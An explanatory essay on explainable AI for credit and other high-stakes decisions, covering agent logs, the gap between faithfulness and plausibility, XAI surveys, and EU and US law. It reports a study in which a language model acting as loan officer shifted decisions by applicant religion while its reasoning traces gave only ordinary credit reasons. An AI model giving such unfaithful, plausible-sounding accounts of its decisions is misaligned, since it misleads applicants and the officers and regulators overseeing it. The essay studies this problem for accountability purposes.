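# Explainable AI as a requirement for high-stakes decisions, and its limits for language-model agents

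## What it means to explain an AI decision

Explainable AI is the branch of AI research that tries to let people understand why a system produced a particular output. Demand for it is strongest for high-stakes decisions, which seriously affect a person's health, liberty, income or rights. Older decision formulas were often short enough to read. In machine learning, a program fits the formula, or model, to past data, and the result can have so many interacting parts that even its builders cannot follow it. In *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) explain why this troubles financial supervisors: they cannot tell whether a bank is using such a model lawfully, unfair treatment of customers can go unnoticed, and nobody can properly question a result without understanding it.

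Suppose a lender refuses a woman's application for a consumer loan. She takes home £2,500 a month and pays £850 of it towards existing debts. There are two versions of this case.

In the first, the lender uses a scoring model that takes a fixed list of facts about her (income, debts, missed payments, length of credit history) and estimates the probability that she will fail to repay. The lender refuses anyone whose estimate is above a cut-off.

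In the second, the lender uses an agent, a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. The agent reads her bank statements, queries a credit bureau, applies the lender's policy and writes the refusal letter. The policy caps debt repayments at 40% of income. Her statements show a payment of £300 a month to her sister. The money is a gift, but the agent counts it as a debt repayment, which brings her repayments to £1,150 a month, or 46% of her income. At the correct figure of 34%, she would have passed.

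People are already building systems close to the second version. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* describes a 2026 prototype that extracts rules from a lender's policy documents and checks applications against them. The prototype caught most of the known policy exceptions, but it also raised some false alarms and tended to interpret the policy conservatively. Its developers present it as an aid to human reviewers.

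### Reading the model, or explaining it afterwards

The lender could explain the decision most directly by giving the applicant the model itself. An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow how it computes its output. The usual example is a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or a verdict. With the tree and her figures, the applicant could work out her result by hand.

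Simpler models can be less accurate, though sometimes only slightly. In *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk*, Davis, Lo and colleagues (2023) compared models on a public dataset of home-equity borrowers. A neural network, which has a great many adjustable numbers, classified 74.75% of cases correctly, while one or two plain rules reached 70% to 72%. This was a proof of concept on one dataset, so the gap could be larger or smaller elsewhere. They also tried random forests, in which many decision trees vote. Nobody can read the combined vote, even though each tree is readable on its own.

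If the lender prefers the less readable model, it can offer a post-hoc explanation, which is produced after the decision by a method separate from the model's own computation. Two forms matter most for credit. A feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to one output. It might show, for instance, that the applicant's debts raised her estimated risk more than her short credit history did. LIME and SHAP are well-known methods for computing such scores. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of telling a refused mortgage applicant that 15% less debt would have meant approval.

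Jung and Bracke (2019), writing on the Bank of England's staff blog, described how they explained the predictions of a default-risk model fitted to data on 6 million UK mortgages. Without looking inside the model, they used trial and error to find which facts drove a given prediction, such as the high price of a borrower's house. They concluded that explaining a complex model this way will always be approximate, because the method summarises an intricate relationship in a few numbers.

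Researchers use "explainability" and "interpretability" inconsistently. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model gave an output and "interpretability" for how its inner workings produced it, and they note that a 2023 document from the US standards agency NIST reverses the two. An earlier NIST report (2021) ties interpretation to the system's purpose and the user's goals. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) observe that many authors use the words interchangeably. From here on, "interpretable" describes only a model that a person can follow, and "explanation" means any account of a decision that somebody offers to somebody else.

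### Language models, reasoning traces and agents

A language model is a program that continues text. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), randomly picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It computes these probabilities using billions of numbers, which developers set by training the model on vast amounts of writing. Because the choice of token is random, the same loan application can receive different answers if it is submitted twice.

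Developers found that language models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps before answering. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The model generates it token by token, like any other text, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the trace can influence the answer. But the model selects each token through internal numerical calculations, and nothing in the procedure ensures that the trace includes everything that influenced them.

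This makes the trace hard to place in either of the older categories. It does not describe the model's inner workings, and it is not a post-hoc explanation, because the same model writes it, usually before producing the answer.

A language model can still make a decision in one go. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) includes a baseline in which a single model receives an application and a fixed guidebook and returns a verdict, with no outside look-ups and no check for missing information. In form this resembles the scoring model: one input, one output. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write it as

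y = f(x),

where x is the application, f the system and y the decision. An explanation then has one thing to account for, the step from x to y.

An agent works in a loop. Zhu and colleagues describe it as a language model surrounded by tools, a memory and a cycle of action and feedback. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, the result comes back as new text, and the model chooses again. The full sequence of an agent's states, actions and observations in one run is its trajectory, which Chaduvula and colleagues write as

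τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T).

At a given step, s is the state of the agent, a is the action it takes, and o is the observation that comes back. T marks the end of the run. For the loan applicant, s₀ is her application and the instruction to assess it. Action a₀ opens her bank statements, and o₀ is their contents. Action a₁ queries the credit bureau, and o₁ is her file. Then the agent sends £1,150 and £2,500 to a calculator, gets back 46%, compares this with the policy and writes the letter.

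The error that led to her refusal occurred between the bank statements and the calculator, and every later step was correct given the one before it. Explaining only the final step would show that 46% exceeds 40%, which is true but does not help her. This is why Chaduvula and colleagues argue that explanations should cover the whole trajectory.

The fourth thing the lender could hand over is an execution log, the record that the software around the model keeps of an agent's tool calls, inputs, outputs and approvals. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the word "harness" for all the code that runs between model calls, including the code that runs the tools and assembles what the model sees. Because the model generates the trace, while the harness writes the log, Chaduvula and colleagues call traces self-reported. They recommend matching each stated intention against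 the logged action and its result.

From a good log, an auditor can establish that the calculator received £1,150 and that the bank statements listed a £300 transfer to a named person, but not why the model treated the transfer as debt. The trace might give no reason. If it does give one ("recurring transfer, probably a private loan"), someone still has to ask whether that was the real cause.

Many logs also record less than this. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that when researchers replayed existing agent trajectories through an automatic rule checker, the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. Nobody could use such a log to confirm that a loan officer approved the refusal before the letter went out. These gaps undermine auditability, which means keeping enough trustworthy evidence for an outsider to reconstruct and judge what a system did.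 In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish auditability from accountability, the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and who bears responsibility. They argue that an agent system cannot be accountable without being auditable.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output, and plausibility is the degree to which it convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for repeatedly conflating the two, and most later work on language models follows their distinction.

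Suppose the scoring model marked the applicant down mainly for her postcode. The lender's second program, trained on letters by human loan officers, generates the explanation that her commitments are high relative to her income. She and the officer who signs the letter both find this believable. But the program learned what refusal letters usually contain, and its explanation has no connection to the scoring model's calculation. Jacovi and Goldberg use this kind of text generator as their example of plausibility without a guarantee of faithfulness. They suggest that such an explanation may be the worst case when a judge relies on it to understand a prediction about reoffending.

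A faithful explanation can also seem implausible. Suppose the model lowered her score because she had repaid an earlier loan ahead of schedule. A letter giving that reason would be faithful, but she would probably think it was a mistake. An analyst who knows that lenders earn less from early repayers might find it sensible. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) makes the general point that plausibility depends on the user's knowledge and biases, and that researchers can measure it by studying users.

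People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model by looking at it. If they could, Jacovi and Goldberg argue, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached any answer.

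Jacovi and Goldberg are just as wary of models that are claimed to be inherently interpretable. For a time, many researchers treated attention, the weights that some language systems place on different words of the input, as an explanation of the system's reasoning, until later studies cast doubt on this. Claims that a model is interpretable therefore need to be tested. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe the decision process itself, so researchers rely on indirect measures that rest on different assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation will be perfectly faithful. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs, which seems the right standard for a lender too.

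Language models widen the gap between faithfulness and plausibility because they are best at producing fluent, sensible-sounding text. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argued that their training pushes their explanations towards plausibility. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues asked language models to act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications, and compared the decisions on pairs of applications that differed in one respect. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, rejected one application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The reasoning trace for the rejection treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, while the trace for the approval treated the same ratio as acceptable given the applicant's creditworthiness. Neither trace cited religion as a factor.

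A single flipped pair could be due to random sampling. The stronger evidence is that, across all 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses in which the decision flipped. The effect is small, the applications are artificial, and Arcuschin and colleagues call it a systematic shift without judging whether it is discrimination. But a loan officer who read either trace alone would have found ordinary credit reasoning and no sign of any other influence.

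The hint test is similar to the comparison of pairs. It adds a cue to the prompt and checks whether the reasoning trace reports the cue's influence. Both methods change the input and observe the decision, so neither has to assume that the trace is accurate.

### Who wants which explanation

Davis and colleagues observe that what counts as an explanation may differ between the parties to a credit decision. Much disagreement about explainable AI arises because people have different readers in mind.

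The applicant wants to know how to get approved next time and whether the refusal was right, and an explanation that serves one purpose may not serve the other. Davis and colleagues generate counterfactuals for the first purpose. Hers is easy to compute. With £150 a month less in repayments, she would have come in at exactly 40%. This accurately describes how the agent applied the policy, but it would lead her to pay down debt to fix a bookkeeping error. To check whether the refusal was right, she needs the inputs, including the £1,150 and the payments behind it. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, distinguish two errors that an applicant might challenge: wrong data, such as the gift to her sister, and flawed decision logic, such as a rule that ignores a relevant fact about her. She does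 not need persuasion. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that the person receiving an explanation wants to understand the decision process, even when the decision is correct, so a system that aims to convince her has a different goal from hers.

The loan officer has to decide, often quickly, whether to let the refusal stand. Davis and colleagues give the officer the main reasons behind each prediction and similar past borrowers for comparison. The danger is overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. An agent's reasoning trace reads like a colleague's notes, which makes it attractive to a busy officer but risky to use alone. An officer who also had the bank statements open would have a better chance of noticing the sister.

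Engineers treat a single refusal mainly as a symptom. They want patterns that hold across many cases, such as the one or two rules with which Davis and colleagues summarise their dataset, and when an agent fails they want to find the step where the failure began. An interpretable model lets them inspect the faulty rule directly. With an agent, they need both the log to find the step and the trace to help them guess the cause. They can then test their guesses by changing the input and running the agent again.

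Regulators ask the broadest questions. They have to check that lenders give some customers reasons, as the law already requires. But Jung and Bracke point out that regulators may also want to know how the model works in general and how it will behave in new conditions. They consider the last question the hardest. If a simple model assumes a straight-line relationship between interest rates and the risk of default, anyone can extend the line to a rate of 10%. With a complex model, somebody has to test it at that rate. Davis and colleagues therefore offer regulators fairness checks and stress tests under extreme scenarios, while they offer the applicant advice about her own file.

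When a customer complains about an agent, the regulator also has to reconstruct the particular run without relying on the lender's word. Nian and colleagues point out that a log can record that a database query took place but omit what the agent asked and what came back. A regulator with such a log would know that the agent had consulted the applicant's records, but could not find the £300. Even a complete log would not settle the complaint if the lender could have altered it undetected, which is why Nian and colleagues count protection against tampering among the conditions for an audit.

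## What the surveys say explanations are for

Researchers have been listing the purposes of explanation for about a decade. DARPA, the US defence research agency, popularised the acronym XAI with a programme that ran from 2017 to 2021. It funded teams to make models easier to explain without losing accuracy, so that users could understand, manage and appropriately trust them. The intended users included intelligence analysts, who have to decide which of a system's alerts to pursue.

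In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (first circulated in 2016), Zachary Lipton complained that papers called models interpretable without agreeing on why interpretability was desirable. The motives he found included trust, fairness, the discovery of causes, and confidence that a model will still work in new conditions. In *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim connected such motives by arguing that people need explanations when nobody can fully write down what a system should do. A lender can measure how often its model predicts default correctly, but it can't list in advance every way the model might be unfair, so somebody has to examine the reasons for its predictions. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought explanation unnecessary where mistakes have minor consequences, or where long experience shows that a system works, as with aircraft collision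 avoidance.

Later surveys mostly rearranged and extended these lists. Adadi and Berrada (2018), in *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, named four purposes: to justify decisions, to keep control of a system, to improve it and to discover new knowledge. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, named nine goals and matched them to audiences. Six purposes cover most of what these lists contain:

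- Trust: the loan officer relies on the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong.
- Finding errors: an engineer notices that the agent counted a gift as a debt.
- Fairness: a regulator can check whether religion or a postcode influenced the decision.
- Accountability: the lender can justify the refusal, and an outsider can work out who is responsible if it was wrong.
- Recourse: the applicant learns what she could change, or what she should dispute.
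- Scientific insight: researchers learn something about the world from the model, such as an early sign of default that no analyst had noticed.

Surveys of agents put more weight on accountability. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) sets six objectives: faithfulness, usefulness, compliance with rules, robustness, equity and auditability. Scientific insight is no longer among them. Faithfulness and robustness (the explanation stays stable when the input changes slightly) are qualities an explanation needs to serve the other purposes. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025), a survey of explanation for language models, goes further and treats explainability as a condition of legitimacy for systems that assist human judgment.

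### Where the purposes conflict

The clearest conflict is between winning trust and finding errors. Suppose the lender could give the loan officer one of two explanations for the refusal. The first is that the applicant's commitments are high relative to her income. The second is a list of the payments that the agent counted as debt, including £300 a month to a private individual. The refusal is wrong, so the better explanation is the list, which would make the officer trust the refusal less. But a lender that chose between them by asking officers how much they trusted the system would probably choose the first. Lipton warned that developers who tune explanations to satisfy people may produce ones that are convincing and misleading.

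DARPA used the word "appropriately" to avoid the problem, but appropriate trust is harder to measure than trust, because researchers have to know when the system was wrong. An explanation can easily raise one and lower the other. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 articles on user studies of explanation and describes an earlier evaluation scheme that lists trust and appropriate trust as separate criteria.

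Expert readers may make this worse. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Han and colleagues, which found that laypeople's trust depended on how faithful an explanation was, while experts' trust depended on how well it matched what they already knew. If so, developers who optimise for experts' approval will tend to produce explanations that repeat the experts' beliefs. That would hide errors and defeat the aim of scientific insight, which is to learn something the experts did not already believe.

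Recourse and accountability conflict because they serve different readers. An auditor wants a complete record, but Raza and colleagues point out that a technically complete trace may be useless to someone who wants to know what to do next. They suggest keeping one detailed record and deriving a different view of it for each audience. This seems right for conflicts between readers, but it doesn't help with the loan officer, a single reader whose one explanation has to both reassure and warn.

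### How the surveys sort methods, and what they assume

Most surveys classify explanation methods in the same three ways. An explanation is either built in, because the model itself is interpretable, or post-hoc, meaning it is produced afterwards for a model that already exists. It is local if it covers one decision, such as the attribution scores for one applicant's refusal, and global if it describes how the model behaves across all applicants. Finally, model-agnostic methods such as LIME and SHAP work on any model because they only feed in inputs and read the outputs, while model-specific methods use the inner workings of one type of model. Grad-CAM uses the internals of an image-recognition network to highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced its prediction.

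Zhang and colleagues describe another way to sort explanations, by the question the user is asking: why, why not, what if, or how to. The counterfactual "15% less debt would have meant approval" answers "how to" and gives the applicant much more to act on than an attribution, which answers "why".

These categories were developed around systems with one input and one output. Chaduvula and colleagues count a model as static even if it loops internally, as long as people evaluate it on a single prediction. A language model that writes three pages of reasoning and then a verdict could therefore fit the categories, but the loan agent does not, because its success depends on the whole run. The word "local" is also ambiguous for the agent, since it could refer to the calculator call, the misreading of the bank statement or the entire run.

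Zhu and colleagues use SHAP to show how an explanation method can break down for agents. SHAP divides the credit for an output among the inputs by comparing the output with and without each input, across every combination of the others. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ combinations, and each needs a meaningful output. A scoring model that uses ten facts about an applicant has 1,024 combinations, and a typical value can replace any missing fact. For an agent, the "inputs" might be a part that reads documents, a part that plans and a part that runs the tools. Without the part that reads, the planner has nothing to work on, and the run fails whatever else is present. Most combinations produce either nothing or a trivial failure, so the resulting credit scores mean little.

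This argument is strong for parts that an agent can't do without, and weaker elsewhere. An agent with five optional look-up tools still runs without one of them, and Raza and colleagues list AgentSHAP among the methods for studying tool use. The loan error, however, occurs in a chain of necessary steps, so Zhu and colleagues' objection applies.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

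Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three kinds of test for explanations. The most demanding gives explanations to real users doing the real task. A less demanding one uses laypeople and a simplified task, and the least demanding replaces people with a numerical proxy, such as the length of a rule.

Researchers have mostly avoided the two kinds of evaluation that involve people. Nauta and colleagues (2023), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, examined about 300 papers from leading AI conferences. One in three papers supported its method with anecdotal evidence alone, and only one in five tested its method with users.

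Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to count how many papers across the whole field test their explanations on people. With a professional librarian, they searched the titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the past decade. Only 253 of these also contained a phrase such as "user interview" or "human feedback". Three people scored each of the 253. They excluded 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had run such tests, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

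The 0.7% is best read as a minimum, because a search of titles and abstracts misses user studies that appear only in the body of a paper, and the 18,254 papers probably include many that propose no method of explanation. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would bring the figure to only 7%. For papers that do propose a method, one in five is probably a better estimate, at least at the leading conferences. More telling, the other 109 of the 237 papers used the vocabulary of human evaluation in their titles or abstracts but did not test their methods with people. Some researchers argued that a method explainable by design needed no test, while others compared their method's output with labels that people had supplied earlier.

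The 128 studies that did involve people were often weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. Many recruited students to stand in for pilots or doctors, and several relied on two or three experts. Many measured plausibility at best, because they asked participants whether they found the output explainable or had them choose between the new method and an obviously defective alternative.

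How much the shortage matters depends on what the explanation is for. Only a study with people can establish whether applicants can use an explanation to get approved next time. But as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, such a study cannot show whether the explanation is faithful.

### How many papers depend on the reasoning trace

Language models gave researchers a very cheap source of explanations, because the reasoning trace arrives along with the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, estimated how many papers rely on it. They took the 1,000 most recent papers on the preprint server arXiv, up to early June 2025, that mentioned chain of thought in the abstract and ran to at least eight pages. They then assigned each paper to one of five levels:

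- L0: the paper makes no claim that the trace explains anything.
- L1: it mentions interpretability only as framing, for instance as an adjective in the abstract.
- L2: it shows traces to readers as explanations, but nothing else in the paper depends on them.
- L3: its method treats the trace as an account of the model's internal computation, for instance by reading traces to diagnose errors.
- L4: it relies on the trace for safety, for instance to detect deception or to argue that a system is safe to deploy.

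At the top two levels, an unfaithful trace is harmful. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while its trace lists no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed the trace would look for the fault in detection when it was in classification.

Of the 1,000 papers, 21.7% had methods or safety arguments that depend on the trace being faithful (18.6% at L3 and 3.1% at L4). Another 15.2% were at L2. The combined share at L3 and L4 was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers, or 40%) and in work on autonomous robots (14 of 37, or 38%). In law and finance it was 23% (3 of 13), but that is too few papers to tell whether the share differs from the average.

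Barez and colleagues used software to classify the 1,000 papers instead of reading them all themselves. A program extracted up to 12,000 characters from each paper, mainly the abstract, the introduction, the conclusions and the sentences around words such as "interpretability". Papers with no such words went straight to L0, and GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, chose the level for the rest. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to consider which specific claims in a paper would become false if someone proved that traces do not reflect the model's computation. If none would, the paper belonged at L2 or below.

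To check the labels, they classified 100 randomly chosen papers by hand. The two sets of labels agreed within one level for 80% of papers. That standard is lenient because the 21.7% depends on the border between L2 and L3, and an L2 label and an L3 label for the same paper count as agreement. The human annotator also rejected 10 papers that GPT-4o had put at L3 or L4. If the sample resembled the full set, GPT-4o had put about 22 papers at those levels, so the annotator rejected nearly half of them. The true share might then be closer to 12%, plus any papers that GPT-4o missed.

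Most of the disagreements involved papers that used traces in a method, such as rewarding a model for good reasoning steps, without claiming that the traces explained anything. GPT-4o's instructions listed rewarding individual steps as an example of L3. The annotator's stricter reading seems better, since rewarding steps can improve a model's answers whether or not the steps are faithful.

The figures had also moved since Barez and colleagues released a draft in July 2025:

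| Papers | July 2025 draft | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 24.4% | 21.7% |
| Medicine | 16 of 42 (38%) | 14 of 35 (40%) |
| Autonomous vehicles (2025) or robots (2026) | 17 of 27 (63%) | 14 of 37 (38%) |
| Law (2025) or law and finance (2026) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |

The drop from 63% to 38% for autonomous systems comes from a change in the survey's question, not in researchers' habits, and it shows how much the shares for single fields depend on definitions. Both versions used the same collection rules and dates. The draft had three classes and counted papers that called chain of thought interpretable and also built a model, system or dataset on it. For the draft, GPT-4o was told that chain of thought is not interpretable, then asked whether the paper claimed otherwise. In the later version, the question is what would fail if the traces were unfaithful, which is closer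 to what a hospital or a lender would need to know.

The monthly share of papers at L3 and L4 did not decline in the sample, which includes no papers after June 2025. Barez and colleagues also examined 276 papers with interpretability as a central goal. Of these, 20 used chain of thought as the means of interpretation, and another 81 used it as a component of their method.

### What surveys of agents add

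Until recently, surveys covered either explanation or agents. Raza and colleagues compare their survey with thirteen earlier ones, nine on explainability or interpretability and four on agents.

The new surveys broadly agree that explanations should cover the system and its whole run. *From Models to Systems*, a survey of language models that use tools, calls for explanations of which tools a system used, how it used them and how the results affected its behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds the real-world outcomes of an agent's actions. For the loan applicant, those outcomes would include the letter that went out and perhaps a mark on her credit file.

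Zhu and colleagues give three reasons why good explanations of a system's parts don't explain the whole system. Each part produces a different kind of evidence: highlighted pixels for an image reader, weights on words for a language model, a list of actions for the tools. Nobody has a common scale for comparing this evidence to decide which part was at fault. Errors also surface late. A misreading at one step may distort the reasoning two steps later and the choice of tool two steps after that, and cause a visible failure only at the end. Finally, a busy system handles many users at once, so an engineer first has to work out which records belong to the failed request.

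They also want to change how researchers judge explanations, so that an explanation succeeds if it helps people predict, prevent and diagnose failures, however accurately it represents the model's internals. This standard is attractive for engineers, who can check a diagnosis by fixing the fault and running the agent again. It is riskier for the loan officer. As Jacovi and Goldberg's example of random highlighting showed, an explanation can improve decisions without describing how the system reached them, and an applicant who disputes a refusal needs that description.

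Raza and colleagues propose a standard record for each decision, the Minimal Explanation Packet. It would contain a summary of the agent's plan and the alternatives it rejected, references to the evidence it retrieved, the inputs and outputs of its tools, any safeguards it triggered, and timestamped signatures. Software would check the packet before releasing the decision, and pass the case to a person if the agent's actions did not match its plan. The packet is still a design, and Raza and colleagues leave user studies and trials in deployed systems to future work. They name three gaps in existing research: accountability for whole trajectories, tracing information back through the tools it came from, and showing how several agents coordinate.

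For *Explainable Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Collaco, Prabha and colleagues (2026) searched four databases in November 2025 and found 1,102 records. They read 72 papers in full and kept nine. Of the 63 they rejected after a full read, 27 described systems that were not really agents, and 17 offered no explanation or an unclear one. All nine remaining systems gave explanations in text, usually as step-by-step reasoning, and most linked it to retrieved guidelines or research. Only two used feature attributions or similar methods, and only two offered any global explanation, so in most cases a hospital could inspect individual answers but would struggle to spot a systematic fault.

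Collaco and colleagues class most of these explanations as "intrinsic", or built-in, because the systems generate them while working. This stretches the old category a long way, from decision trees to reasoning traces. A hospital that bought an "intrinsically explainable" agent might reasonably expect a computation it could follow, but get a reasoning trace instead. Collaco and colleagues warn that such traces may be plausible rationalisations. One of the nine systems, DSM5AgentFlow, links patients' answers to psychiatric criteria and produces assessments that its developers describe as transparent and auditable, but they did not formally test this with users.

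Other fields may be no further along. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 45 agents that analyse data and build models, and found that over 90% had no explicit trust and safety mechanisms. The survey counts explainability and auditing among these mechanisms.

Collaco and colleagues found that none of the nine healthcare systems had had a prospective trial in a clinic, and that none of the nine studies clearly described how a clinician would supervise the agent, check its work or step in while it was running. They ask for standard tests of whether explanations are faithful, whether clinicians understand them and whether they improve decisions.

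## What the law requires an explanation to do

The laws on automated decisions in the EU and the United States require one party to give another information about a decision, but they differ in what information they require. They mostly leave it to lenders and hospitals to check whether their explanations are faithful.

An explanation can give a cause, a reason or a record. In the loan case, the cause of the refusal was that the agent counted a gift as a debt. The reason was that repayments of 46% of income exceed the lender's cap of 40%. The records include the bank statements and the £1,150 figure sent to the calculator. Most of these laws require reasons, and some require records. None explicitly requires causes, but EU data protection law and US credit law come close because both require the real reasons.

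The applicant's rights depend on where she applies. Her figures are in pounds, but suppose she received the same refusal in an EU country and in the United States.

### The dispute over the GDPR

Two articles on automated decisions in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, matter most to the applicant. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In those cases she can still demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" from the controller, the organisation that decides how to use her data.

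Recital 71 lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards people should have, but neither article contains the word "explanation". Courts use recitals, the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, to interpret its articles, but recitals create no rights by themselves.

Goodman and Flaxman, in a paper first circulated in 2016, wrote that the GDPR would effectively create a right to explanation. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist...*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) disagreed. They pointed out that legislators had considered putting a right to explanation in the binding text but had left it in the recital. They also noted that Article 15 repeats a phrase from Articles 13 and 14, which set out what controllers must disclose when they collect data. There is no decision to explain at that stage, so they argued that the phrase can only mean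 information about how the system works in general.

In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), Selbst and Powles replied that information is meaningful only if the person can do something with it. Someone with the right to contest a decision needs to know enough about it to do so. Margot Kaminski similarly wrote in 2019 that a person with a right to correction has to be able to see the errors. The European consumer organisation BEUC quotes the passage in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026).

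Under the first reading, the lender could tell the loan applicant that it compares debt repayments with income and applies a cap of 40%. Under the second, it would also have to tell her something about her own case, such as that it had counted £1,150.

### What the Court of Justice decided

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered the question on 27 February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit standing as insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary on the case, says her credit score was in fact good.

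CK asked for the logic behind the assessment. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the agency gave her limited information and invoked business secrecy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered it to provide more, and a court upheld the order, but the agency still provided nothing more. When CK tried to enforce the order, the Vienna administrative court asked the CJEU what the agency had to disclose.

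According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the controller must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied". The person has to be able to understand which of her data the controller used in the automated decision, and how. The court reasoned largely from purpose, as Selbst and Powles had. Article 15 exists partly so that people can use their right under Article 22 to contest a decision, which they can't do without an explanation of it.

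The word "actually" brings this standard close to faithfulness. A believable account of how credit scoring usually works would not meet it, and neither would a letter from a system that had learned to imitate loan officers. The accuracy of the information CK had received was one of the issues in the case, but the court did not say how to check that an explanation matches the calculation.

The court also held that handing over an algorithm is not enough, because a complex formula is neither concise nor intelligible to the person. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* adds that a detailed description of every step is not enough either. A lender therefore can't assume that publishing an interpretable model meets the requirement. A decision tree with four questions would probably meet it, but a readable formula with eighty terms might not.

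Instead, the court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. The loan applicant would be told that £150 a month less in repayments would have brought her to the cap, which is accurate but doesn't reveal the lender's mistake. But she is also entitled to learn how the lender used her data, and that seems clearly to include the explanation "we treated your transfers to your sister as debt".

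The right still applies when trade secrets are involved. A controller that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled out national laws that, as a rule, deny access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. CK could therefore still receive less than the full account, but the agency could no longer decide that by itself.

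The right has a large gap because it covers only decisions a machine takes alone. In an earlier case, SCHUFA Holding (C-634/21, decided in 2023), the CJEU narrowed the gap by ruling that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 22 would probably still cover a refusal if a loan officer signs whatever the agent produces. If the officer opened the bank statements and reconsidered the case, the refusal might fall outside Article 22, and the applicant would then have to rely on another law.

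### The AI Act and its postponed duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers part of that gap. It distinguishes providers, which build an AI system or put their name to it, from deployers, which use it. A lender that builds its own agent is both. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk systems, including those used to assess people's creditworthiness, to hire, and to decide who gets public benefits.

Article 12, as published on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that providers, deployers and authorities can spot risks and monitor how the systems operate. The Act sets minimum log contents, such as start and end times and the people who verified a result, only for systems that identify people remotely by biometrics. Existing agent logs often lack timestamps and approvals. Article 12 does not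 specifically require either for a credit agent, so a regulator would have to argue that a log without them falls short of the "appropriate" traceability the article requires. Other articles require providers and deployers to keep logs for at least six months, but the applicant gets no right to see them.

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must also cover any features that help to explain the output, but only "where applicable", which allows for a system with very few such features.

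Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They should be able to interpret the output, override it or stop the system, and they should stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. This is the closest any of these laws comes to addressing overreliance by the loan officer. But the requirement is that people be able to oversee the system, and an explanation is only one possible way to help them do so.

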